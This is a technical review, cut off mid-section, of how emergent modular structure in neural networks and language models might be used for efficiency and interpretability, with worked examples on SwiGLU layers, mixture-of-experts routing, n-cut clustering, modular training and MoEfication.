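# Using emergent modular structure to make large language models more efficient and interpretable

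## Modular structure and the two uses proposed for it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training adjusts its billions of weights without specifying how to divide the work among them. Researchers still find groups of neurons in trained networks that seem to belong together, because they connect strongly to each other, respond to the same inputs or serve the same kind of task. This modular structure is called emergent because no designer put it there. People have proposed two uses for it. Running only the groups that an input needs would reduce the computation, and studying the model group by group would make it easier to understand.

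In their survey *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) found no universally agreed definition of "modular". The properties they collected under the word range from limited interaction between parts to specialisation, reuse and replaceability. Telling these properties apart requires some knowledge of the layer where researchers most often look for groups in language models.

### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

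Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. The model receives text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes each token through the stack as a list of numbers, the vector $x$. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward layer processes each token separately through a wide row of neurons.

A neuron $i$ has incoming weights $w_i$ and outgoing weights $v_i$. It multiplies the token's vector by its incoming weights, passes the result through a simple function $\sigma$, and adds its outgoing weights to the layer's output in proportion to what comes out. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, write the whole layer, without its constant terms, as a sum over its $n$ neurons:

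$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

The number $\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$ is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when it is well away from zero. In many older models, $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns every negative number into zero.

Because the layer is a sum over its neurons, their order makes no difference. We can sort the neurons into groups, add up each group and then add the totals together, and the output stays the same. Grouping saves work only when some groups are left out. A neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing, so skipping it causes no error, but it is hard to identify such neurons before computing their activations.

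Most recent models use a gated linear unit (GLU), in which a separate gate scales each neuron's output for each token. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several kinds. In the one that caught on, SwiGLU, a neuron has gate weights $g_i$ and input weights $u_i$ as well as outgoing weights:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Swish}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Across all neurons, the three sets of weights form three matrices, which *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the gate, up and down projections. A plain layer has only two matrices, so Shazeer cut the gated layers from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. The prediction error (log-perplexity on unseen text) still fell from 1.677 to 1.636. He offered no explanation and credited "divine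 benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted the design, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

The change from ReLU to Swish affects the skipping of inactive neurons because ReLU produces exact zeros, whereas Swish mostly produces small numbers. An "inactive" neuron in a SwiGLU model is therefore usually one whose contribution falls below a chosen threshold.

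### Layers built from experts

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) has the division built in: its designers replace the feed-forward layer with many small feed-forward networks, the experts, and only a few of them run for each token. A small component, the router, makes the choice. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, set out the standard version. The router holds one vector $e_i$ for each of the $N$ experts and compares it with the token:

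$$s_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i(x\cdot e_i),\qquad h=x+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }K} s_i\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x)$$

The softmax turns the $N$ comparisons into positive shares that add up to one. For each token, the model runs only the $K$ experts with the largest shares and weights each expert's output by its share. The parameters used for one token are the model's active parameters.

Dai and colleagues changed this design in two ways. First, they split the experts into smaller ones and ran more of them. This keeps the amount of computation the same but raises the number of possible combinations from 120, when choosing 2 experts out of 16, to more than 4.4 billion, when choosing 8 out of 64. Second, they added shared experts, which run for every token regardless of what the router chooses. They reasoned that all tokens need some common knowledge, and that without shared experts, several experts would each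 learn their own copy of it.

Left alone, a router tends to fall into a rut. It sends most tokens to a few experts, those experts get most of the training, and the others never become useful. Developers counter this with a load-balancing loss, a training penalty for uneven use. *Switch Transformers* (2021) simplified an earlier version of it, and *ST-MoE* (2022) spells the formula out:

$$\text{loss}=\alpha\,N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

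Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. With four experts in perfectly even use, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 1/4 and the expression after $\alpha$ equals 1. If one expert gets all the tokens and all the probability, it equals 4. The factor $\alpha$, 0.01 in *ST-MoE*, keeps the penalty from outweighing the main goal of predicting text. Dai and colleagues warn that too much balance harms performance, and they kept the penalty on individual experts small. The formula also counts tokens without regard to their subject. If a batch were all chemistry, a router that sent it to a few chemistry experts would incur the full penalty.

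Any grouping of a dense layer's neurons leaves its output unchanged, so an engineer can also split a trained dense layer into experts and then add a router. Researchers first tried this method, called post-hoc conversion, on models with ReLU neurons. How well it works depends on how the neurons are grouped, and there is more than one way to group them.

### Three meanings of "modular"

A cluster is a group of neurons that an algorithm has put together because their weights or activations are related. A module is a cluster that serves its own function, so removing it harms that function more than others. A toy example shows that grouping neurons by weights, by activations or by function can give very different results.

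Suppose a layer has four inputs, $x_1$ to $x_4$, four outputs, $y_1$ to $y_4$, and eight ReLU neurons. Each neuron reads one input and writes to one output. For every token, either $x_1$ and $x_3$ are positive and $x_2$ and $x_4$ are zero, or the reverse. Later layers use $y_1$ and $y_3$ to write computer code, and $y_2$ and $y_4$ to write French.

| Neuron | Reads | Writes to | Connected side | Fires when | Needed for |
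|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ | $y_1$ | left | $x_1$, $x_3$ positive | code |
| 2 | $x_1$ | $y_2$ | left | $x_1$, $x_3$ positive | French |
| 3 | $x_2$ | $y_1$ | left | $x_2$, $x_4$ positive | code |
| 4 | $x_2$ | $y_2$ | left | $x_2$, $x_4$ positive | French |
| 5 | $x_3$ | $y_3$ | right | $x_1$, $x_3$ positive | code |
| 6 | $x_3$ | $y_4$ | right | $x_1$, $x_3$ positive | French |
| 7 | $x_4$ | $y_3$ | right | $x_2$, $x_4$ positive | code |
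| 8 | $x_4$ | $y_4$ | right | $x_2$, $x_4$ positive | French |

Neurons in the same layer do not connect to each other directly, so "strongly connected" here means that they share inputs and outputs. By this definition, the layer splits into two clusters, neurons 1–4 and neurons 5–8, which have no inputs or outputs in common. Deleting neurons 1–4 damages code and French equally, so that cluster is not a module for either task. Neurons 1, 2, 5 and 6 fire together, but they serve both tasks too. The module for code consists of neurons 1, 3, 5 and 7, which neither form one connected group nor fire at the same time. Any group from one column shares two of its four neurons with any group from another, which is the average overlap expected by chance.

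Real networks need not be this extreme, but experiments show that separate wiring does not guarantee separate function. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks from two densely connected halves and varied the number of links between them. Each half saw one handwritten digit, and the task required the halves to exchange roughly one bit of information. The usual score for structural modularity, $Q$, measures how much the share of connections inside groups exceeds what chance would give, and in this set-up it cannot exceed 0.5. At 0.4, with about one in nine of the possible links between the halves present, the halves were still only weakly specialised. Strong specialisation appeared close to the maximum. These are toy networks with 25 neurons in each half, so the numbers do not carry over to language models.

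Grouping neurons by whether they fire together is no more reliable. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, analysed 249 small digit-recognising networks and clustered each network's neurons using several measures. Some measures compared how neurons respond to inputs, and others compared how they affect the output. Measures of the same kind mostly produced similar clusters, but the clusters differed greatly between the two kinds. They also found that dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, sharply raised the modularity score by turning neurons into near-copies of each other. A high score can therefore reflect redundancy rather than a division of labour.

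*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) started from function, searching several types of network for the subset of weights that each task needs. Similarity in content did not make tasks share more weights. The sharing mostly came from trivial overlaps in the tasks' inputs and outputs.

The evidence for language models at this coarse level is mixed. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) linked the components of three Llama-type models to the skills that various test questions require, and grouped components with similar skills. The groups had distinct mixtures of skills, but the mixtures did not match standard categories such as memory or language. Retraining only the group that fitted a skill gave no clear gain in accuracy over retraining an equal number of random components. This test is indirect, since the best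 place to add a skill may not be where the model already stores it, but claims about modules do need to be checked against chance in this way.

### The efficiency claim and the interpretability claim

In *Configurable Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose using modular structure for both efficiency and interpretability. They call the functional parts of a model "bricks", which can be as small as a neuron or as large as a whole model, and they distinguish the emergent bricks that form in pretraining from those that developers add later. They argue that any one instruction needs only a subset of the model's parameters, so a system could save computation by running only the relevant bricks. They also argue that people could observe which bricks become active, trace an answer to the knowledge behind it, and review a model's safety brick by brick instead of all at once,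 repairing or replacing the bricks that cause bad behaviour. They leave the problem of accurately sorting neurons into bricks to future research.

The two claims depend on different properties of the network, so success with one use is weak evidence for the other. In the toy layer, a computer can skip neurons 3, 4, 7 and 8 whenever $x_2$ and $x_4$ are zero without changing the output. This halves the work but doesn't help explain the layer, because the skipped group mixes code and French. A researcher can use the code module to decide where to look, but some of its neurons fire for every token, so the computer can never skip the whole module without changing the output. If the user wants only code, the computer can skip the French neurons, but this does change the output and is safe only as long as nobody asks for French.

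The basic tool for testing function is ablation, in which researchers replace or remove the activity of chosen neurons and see what the model can no longer do. Ablation gives better evidence of causation than observing activity does, but it can mislead. Béna and Goodman cite neuroscience work in which damage to a single area suggested the wrong function for it. Ablation also shows only that a group of neurons is necessary, while efficiency requires the group to be sufficient as well, because the rest of the model will be switched off.

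Groups of neurons have a rival as units of study. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, it finds a dictionary $D$ and a code $z$ for the activations $h$ such that

$$h\approx Dz,\qquad z=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h+b_{\text{in}}),$$

with only a few entries of $z$ different from zero. The features are often easier to name than neurons are, but the "≈" hides a loss. When researchers put a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, its predictions became as poor as those of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports. A dictionary is also an extra network that someone must train for each layer under study. A group of neurons is part of the model itself, so studying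 it involves no such approximation, and a computer can skip it. Whether it means anything to a human reader is a separate matter.

### What skipping a quarter of the neurons saves

Papers on skipping neurons usually report sparsity, the share of neurons or weights that the computer skips. At 25% sparsity, the computer uses the other 75%. Contextual sparsity means that the skipped set changes with each input, depending on which neurons would be nearly inactive. A sparsity figure for the feed-forward layers always overstates the saving for the whole model.

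*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, 14,336 SwiGLU neurons per layer and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each neuron has three sets of 4,096 weights.

$$3\times 4{,}096\times 14{,}336\times 32\approx 5.64\text{ billion feed-forward weights}$$

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists a total of 8.03 billion weights for the nearly identical Llama 3.1, so feed-forward layers make up 70% of the model. The attention layers hold another 1.34 billion weights, and the tables that convert between tokens and vectors hold 1.05 billion. Skipping a quarter of the neurons avoids using 1.41 billion weights, or about 18% of the total. Even if running time fell in exact proportion, the model would run only 1.21 times as fast. Skipping three quarters would avoid using 53% of the weights.

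Those percentages refer to the weights used in the arithmetic. They are even lower for long texts, because attention must also compare each token with all the earlier ones, and that work does not decrease.

Skipping different neurons for each token saves computation but not memory, because any skipped neuron may be needed for a later token. Llama 3 8B occupies about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and all of it has to stay available. Only permanent removal frees space, about 2.8 gigabytes for a quarter of the neurons. Mixtures of experts have the same limitation. The 16-billion-parameter model of Dai and colleagues performs about as well as the dense LLaMA2 7B with about 40% of the computation, but it has more than twice as many weights to store.

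Of the three, elapsed time is the one users notice and the hardest to predict. When a model writes one token at a time for a single user, the computer spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so skipping some weights can save time. The saving shrinks when the model serves many users at once, because their tokens use different neurons. Graphics processors also work best on large, regular blocks of numbers. Xiao and colleagues note that running many small bricks one after another leaves part of the processor idle, and that choosing bricks and moving them through memory also takes time.

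Their own measurements show that sparsity can fail to make a model faster. In the chat version of Llama 3 8B, they switched off the 70% of neurons with the weakest activations for each token, and performance hardly changed. The test shows that most neurons matter little for any given token. However, it saved no time, because they first computed every neuron's activation to find the weakest ones. Saving time would require predicting the weak neurons with little computation, or grouping neurons so that one decision switches hundreds of them on or off.

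### Three questions for every case

A reader can put the same questions to each experiment that claims to find or use modular structure.

Clustering algorithms return clusters whatever the data, so evidence of modular structure needs a comparison with random groups of the same size, an untrained network, or both. Zhang and colleagues used both controls when they divided the layers of T5, an older Google language model, into experts by clustering the neurons. They counted the experts that held more neurons for telling word senses apart than chance would explain. The share was 34%, compared with 25% for random groups of the same trained neurons and less than 2% in an untrained network. Most of the effect therefore came from training, and grouping added a modest amount. For neurons that predict the answers to language tasks such as judging sentiment, the clustered experts did far better than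 random groups, at 12% against less than 1%.

When a model runs only a selected group of its neurons, the fair comparisons for its accuracy are the full model, the same model with an equal number of neurons removed at random, and a smaller dense model that uses the same amount of compute. The result also depends on the test text, because a group that suffices for one kind of text may fail on another.

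Modular structure makes a model more efficient in practice if it saves measured time or memory on real hardware, after including the time and memory the router uses. It makes the model more interpretable if knowing the groups lets a researcher predict or change what the model does, beyond what studying single neurons or sparse-autoencoder features already allows.

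## Clustering neurons by their connections

The simplest way to look for groups of neurons is to examine the weights, because researchers can read these from a trained network without running it on any data. They treat the network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the connections between them, and divide it where the connections are weakest. Most of this work used small image classifiers instead of language models. It is still relevant because it produced a strict control for claims about modular structure and an early test of whether researchers can infer what neurons do from how they are connected.

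### Cutting a network into groups

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, made every neuron a point, including the inputs and outputs. They drew a line between neurons in adjacent layers and gave it the absolute value of the weight, so a weight of −3 counts the same as a weight of 3. A neuron's degree is the sum of the weights on its lines, and the volume of a group $X$, written $\mathrm{vol}(X)$, is the sum of its neurons' degrees. If $W(X,\bar X)$ is the total weight of the lines that leave the group, then the normalised cut (n-cut) of a division into $k$ groups is

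$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

A low n-cut means that connections are strong inside the groups and weak between them. If we pick a group at random and then follow one of its neurons' lines, choosing heavier lines more often, the n-cut divided by $k$ is the probability that the line leads out of the group.

An example network has two inputs ($a_1$, $a_2$), two hidden neurons ($h_1$, $h_2$) and two outputs ($o_1$, $o_2$). Connections of weight 3 run from $a_1$ through $h_1$ to $o_1$, and from $a_2$ through $h_2$ to $o_2$. The four remaining connections have weight 1.

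| Division | Weight cut | Volumes | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1,h_1,o_1$ and $a_2,h_2,o_2$ | 4 | 16 and 16 | 4/16 + 4/16 = 0.50 |
| $a_1$ and the other five | 4 | 4 and 28 | 4/4 + 4/28 = 1.14 |
| $a_1,h_2,o_1$ and $a_2,h_1,o_2$ | 12 | 16 and 16 | 12/16 + 12/16 = 1.50 |

Splitting the network down the middle cuts at least as much weight as splitting off $a_1$ alone. Normalisation distinguishes the two splits because $a_1$ alone has no connections inside its group. In the best division, a connection has a 25% chance of leading out of its group.

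Checking every division would take far too long in a real network, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which approximates the best division. Let $A$ be the table of line weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix of degrees. The algorithm computes $L=D^{-1}(D-A)$ and takes the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and here it has one number per neuron. In these eigenvectors, strongly connected neurons tend to have similar numbers. Each neuron therefore gets $k$ coordinates, and k-means, a standard clustering method, groups the neurons whose coordinates lie close together. In the small example, the first eigenvector has the same value for all six neurons. The second is +1 for $a_1$, $h_1$ and $o_1$ and −1 for the others, which gives the best division.

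Because clustering always returns groups, Filan and colleagues used two controls. First, they compared the trained network with randomly initialised ones to see whether training changed anything. For the stricter control, they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, clustered the result, and repeated this 50 times. Shuffling keeps the same weights and changes only their arrangement. This matters because a few large weights among many small ones make any graph easier to cut. In the example, a shuffle might attach both strong first-layer connections to $a_1$. The best n-cut would then be 0.76, which is worse than that of the original arrangement.

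### How often trained networks beat their shuffles

Filan and colleagues trained their main networks, which had four fully connected hidden layers of 256 neurons each, to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). After ordinary training, they pruned the networks, removing 90% of the weights in stages while training continued. They chose pruning because pressure to limit the number of connections is a plausible cause of modularity in brains.

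With 12 clusters, untrained networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. Training on digits lowered the average to 10.02, compared with 10.17 for shuffled networks, and pruning lowered it to 8.88, compared with 9.18 for shuffled networks. Most of the drop from pruning came from having fewer connections, since the shuffled networks' n-cuts fell nearly as much. But pruning also doubled the gap between trained and shuffled networks, from 0.14 to 0.30. In networks trained with dropout, the gap grew from 0.33 to 0.90, which fits the sharp rise in modularity that Lange and colleagues found with dropout.

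These differences are reliable but small. An n-cut of 8.88 means that 74% of a typical cluster's connection weight leads out of the cluster, compared with 77% after shuffling. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Filan and colleagues repeated the experiment with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and treated each filter channel as a neuron. They also varied the penalty on large weights. An L1 penalty grows with a weight's absolute size, and an L2 penalty grows with its square. The table shows how many networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles. They trained VGG, a deeper convolutional design, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Its L2 column includes networks that also used dropout.

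| Network | Pruned | No penalty, or dropout only | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | no | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Fully connected | yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Small convolutional | no | 3 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Small convolutional | yes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| VGG | no | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| VGG | yes | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 10 |

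Of the 210 networks, 70 were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions. Every plain fully connected network passed this test, but the same was not true of other designs, and pruning sometimes removed the effect instead of strengthening it. The L2 results for fully connected networks need extra caution because Filan and colleagues retrained any network whose n-cut was near zero, judging that such values reflected a few disconnected neurons and not the bulk of the network.

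Six larger networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, each beat at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. The margin could be tiny: ResNet-50 scored 4.125, against 4.185 for its shuffled versions. The result also depends on the number of clusters. When Filan and colleagues divided their pruned digit and clothing networks into only two clusters, none beat the control.

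The 2020 version used four clusters and 320 shuffles. Among networks trained without dropout, all ten trained on clothing images and seven of the ten trained on digits were more clusterable than every one of their shuffles, but only one of the ten trained on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 was. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than every one of their shuffles.

Filan and colleagues also investigated where the clusters come from. They trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. When there were too many images to learn, none of the 20 networks was more clustered than all its shuffles. With only 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clustered than their shuffles. The training procedure therefore does not produce clusters unless the network learns something.

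Their next two experiments help show whether a computer could skip clusters. In one, each image showed two digits side by side and the network had to add them, so it could process the halves separately. After pruning, these networks beat the shuffled average by 0.72, compared with 0.11 when both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. In the other, they mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines to see whether different kinds of image would produce separate clusters. The n-cuts fell between those for digits alone and lines alone, so mixing gave no sign of extra clustering. The line pictures are artificial, which limits the conclusion. Still, the results suggest that these clusters reflect computations that run side by side on every input, which a computer cannot skip.

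### Whether the clusters do anything distinct

A low n-cut does not show what a cluster does. To test function, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They clustered neurons by weights and, separately, by how strongly their activations correlated. Neither method was clearly better overall.

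In the lesion tests, Hod and colleagues disconnected a group of neurons and measured how much accuracy fell. More clusters were unusually important than chance would explain, but the typical cluster was often no more important than a random group. They express the average comparison as a score between 0 and 2, where 1 means no difference. For clusters based on the weights of the whole network, a VGG network trained on ImageNet scored 1.21 and one trained on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.68. The CIFAR-10 network had a few clusters that mattered a great deal and many that mattered less than random neurons.

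If a cluster were a module for recognising ships, removing it would harm the network's recognition of ships more than of other classes. Hod and colleagues measured the gap in harm between the most and least affected classes. In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method tested, the average gap was smaller for real clusters than for random groups. Even in the ImageNet network, where removing a cluster did more damage overall, the damage was spread more evenly across classes.

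The second kind of test, feature visualisation, gave a more positive result. It adjusts an image's pixels to excite a chosen group of neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can excite the whole group, the neurons probably respond to related features. In the two VGG networks trained on ImageNet, the best image excited weight-based clusters roughly 9% to 20% more than random groups. Some of this difference is expected, because the clustering groups neurons that receive input from the same earlier neurons. Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups that deserve closer study, and note that it does not identify what a group does.

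### Training a network to keep its clusters apart

Developers can try to separate clusters that ordinary training would leave entangled. Filan and colleagues gave neurons random tags before training, strengthening connections between neurons with the same tag and weakening the others. The n-cut fell from 8.88 to 5.75 in pruned digit networks with no loss of accuracy, but it barely changed in convolutional networks. A penalty on the eigenvalues lowered the n-cut of small pruned networks from 7.11 to 5.51 but reduced accuracy by almost four percentage points. Because the tags were random, the first method shows that a network can have strong clusters whose layout is unrelated to the task.

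Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, extended the approach to language models. The latest version of the paper has the more neutral title *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They divide the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix $W$ into $k$ clusters each, pair them up, and measure the share of squared weight that stays inside a pair:

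$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

In the six-neuron example, each layer of connections has two weights of 3 inside the clusters and two weights of 1 between them, so $C=18/20=0.9$. Complete separation gives 1, and a random division into equal clusters gives about $1/k$.

For existing models, they used a version of spectral clustering that handles one layer at a time. They found the clusters "highly enmeshed", as their results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, show. The last column gives the result after two passes of further training that rewarded separation.

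| Clusters | Random division | Pythia-70m as released | After training for separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

With four or eight clusters, the released model did no better than a random division. The score of 0.60 for two clusters is also weak evidence, because an algorithm that searches for a good division will usually find one slightly better than average even in pure noise. A shuffled control would be a stricter test. However, the scores may be too low, because the published algorithm groups inputs and outputs in separate steps and may pair them poorly. The result does not contradict Filan and colleagues, who found that image networks were more clustered than shuffled versions, but that most connection weight still crossed between clusters.

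The training method adds $C$ to the usual objective. If $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward, training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}-\lambda C$$

Golechha and colleagues call the added term the clusterability loss. They first tried starting from clusters found in the network, but the advantage disappeared during training. They therefore divided the neurons in each layer, in their existing order, into equal blocks. The developer chooses this structure, so it is no longer emergent.

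They tested the method on small digit and photograph classifiers, on a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock), and on the language models GPT-2 small, Pythia-70m and Gemma-1B. The one-layer transformer solved its task completely with every component fully separated, and they report no loss of overall performance on the small image tasks. In GPT-2 small, they increased the separation of each feed-forward matrix until the separation stopped improving or performance began to suffer. The final separation varied between layers, and in every layer except the first it was lower for the output matrix than for the input matrix. Gemma did worse on chemistry questions when it was modular.

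The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one behaviour, and each was found by removing connections that made no difference to a given label. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than circuits in the modular one. On handwritten digits, the difference ranged from 8% to 68%. However, with four equal blocks, three quarters of the possible connections in a layer run between blocks, and the training pushes all of these towards zero. Some of the reduction may come from this sparsity alone. Comparing the modular network with an equally sparse one without blocks would show how much.

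Later results did not support the early claim that the clusters specialise. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots reported that clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 labels. The February 2025 version of the later paper repeated this and extended it to language models. The latest version (July 2025) still reports smaller circuits but finds no more task specialisation in modular models than in ordinary ones.

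One language-model experiment helps to explain the change. Golechha and colleagues took samples that a model handled correctly, switched off all but one of its four clusters, and checked whether it still answered correctly. In an ordinary model, no single cluster was enough for about 30% of the samples, and in the modular model this fell to about 1%. However, the modular model's clusters were largely interchangeable rather than specialised, since for many samples any of three clusters was enough by itself.

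### Brain-Inspired Modular Training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, let the groups form during training instead of fixing them in advance. Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, gives each neuron a position in space and charges for long connections, as a brain has to pay for long nerve fibres. If $d$ is the distance between two neurons and $w$ the weight between them, the training objective becomes

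$$\ell=\ell_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{connections}} d\,|w|$$

plus a similar charge for constant terms. Every few hundred steps, the method also swaps the positions of neurons within a layer when this shortens the connections. Swapping leaves the network's output unchanged, but it frees neurons that gradual training would leave stranded far from their partners.

In a toy task, Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute two formulas, one using only $x_1$ and $x_3$ and the other only $x_2$ and $x_4$. The network split into two separate parts, one for each formula. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on one formula task rose about tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013.

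Parts of a network that look separate do not always have separate jobs. A network trained on modular addition formed three visible parts, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the parts to voters who correct each other's errors. The layout was also unstable. Random changes of about one millionth to the starting weights noticeably altered the connections in the later layers. The researchers caution that the method might not work at larger scales.

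*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether such training helps software find circuits in a small digit classifier. The target was the circuit of neurons that detect closed circles. The software ran the network on an 8 and on a 3, copied one neuron's activation from the first run into the second, and measured how far the output moved towards the output for an 8. The neurons with the largest effect formed the circuit.

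For circles, the gap between the circuit's output and the full network's output was 8.94 with ordinary training, 2.34 with a plain L1 penalty and 1.27 with the full brain-inspired method. For straight lines, the gaps were 7.12, 1.38 and 1.33, and the last two are too close to tell apart. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the network sparse, which the L1 penalty does even though it ignores distance. The search was only about 2% faster than in the ordinary network, while the swaps raised training memory by about half. Nainani also warns that fitting a network into fewer neurons may make each one respond to several unrelated things, which would make a small circuit harder to understand.

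### One division for every input

Clustering neurons by their weights has so far helped interpretability researchers choose which groups to examine. It has produced groups with nameable functions only in toy tasks whose structure the researchers already knew. Because it needs no data, it is an easy first step.

The problem for efficiency is more basic, because clustering the weights gives the same division of the network for every input. Skipping neurons requires a rule for choosing which clusters each input needs, and neither the n-cut nor $C$ depends on the input. Two neurons with the same connections to the rest of the network may fire together constantly or never, depending on the input and on the signs of their weights, which the n-cut ignores.

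Adding such a rule afterwards would not be enough either. In the image networks of Filan and colleagues, about three quarters of a cluster's connection weight led to other clusters, so a cluster running alone would lose most of its input. Training the clusters to be separate removes that obstacle, but if several clusters can each do the same job, it makes more sense to delete the spare ones permanently than to choose among them for each token. Removing connections also saves no time by itself. Nainani's brain-inspired network took 65.8 seconds to classify 500,000 images, compared with 64.7 seconds for the network with the plain L1 penalty.

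Newer work still uses spectral clustering but defines the graph's edges differently. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* uses a method that breaks each layer's weights into small learned components. The paper links two components, even in different layers, when their importance rises and falls together across many inputs, and it recovered the known circuits of synthetic models. Engineers who convert trained layers into experts also need data from real inputs, because they have to build a router even when they group neurons by weights.

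## Early experiments that split trained layers into experts

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) combined clusters of neurons with a router that chooses among them for each token. Much of the later work on splitting trained layers into experts builds on their method. They began by measuring how many neurons fire in T5, an older Google language model. In the version with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. If a router could predict which neurons would fire, the computer could skip nearly all the others without changing the output.

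### Grouping neurons that fire together

A neuron fires when its incoming weights match the token's vector, so neurons with similar incoming weights tend to fire for the same tokens. Zhang and colleagues therefore clustered the incoming weights with k-means, which assigns each neuron to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They used a balanced version that gives every group the same number of neurons, because experts of equal size are easier to run in parallel.

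Suppose a layer has two inputs and six ReLU neurons, and we want two experts, A and B, with three neurons each. The centres start at the weights of neurons 1 and 5.

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Squared distance to (4, 0) | Squared distance to (0, 4) | Expert | Activation for token (2, −1) | Activation for token (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 0 | 32 | A | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 1) | 1 | 25 | A | 7 | 0 |
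| 3 | (3, 1) | 2 | 18 | A | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | (3, 2) | 5 | 13 | B | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | (0, 4) | 32 | 0 | B | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | (1, 4) | 25 | 1 | B | 0 | 7 |

Ordinary k-means would put neurons 1–4 in expert A, since all four are closer to the first centre. Expert A has only three places, so the balanced version moves the neuron whose move adds the least distance. Moving neuron 4 adds 13 − 5 = 8, while moving neuron 3 would add 16. The centres then shift to the averages of their groups, about (3.7, 0.7) and (1.3, 3.3). Neuron 4 is still closer to A's centre, but moving it still adds the least distance, so the groups stay as they are.

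The last two columns show a drawback of making the experts equal in size. Expert B contains every neuron that fires for the token (−1, 2), but for the token (2, −1), a router that runs only expert A misses neuron 4, which supplies 4 of the total activation of 24.

The second way of grouping uses activations directly. Zhang and colleagues ran the model on its training examples and linked every pair of neurons $n$ and $m$ by their co-activation,

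$$c(n,m)=\sum_{x}a_n(x)\,a_m(x),$$

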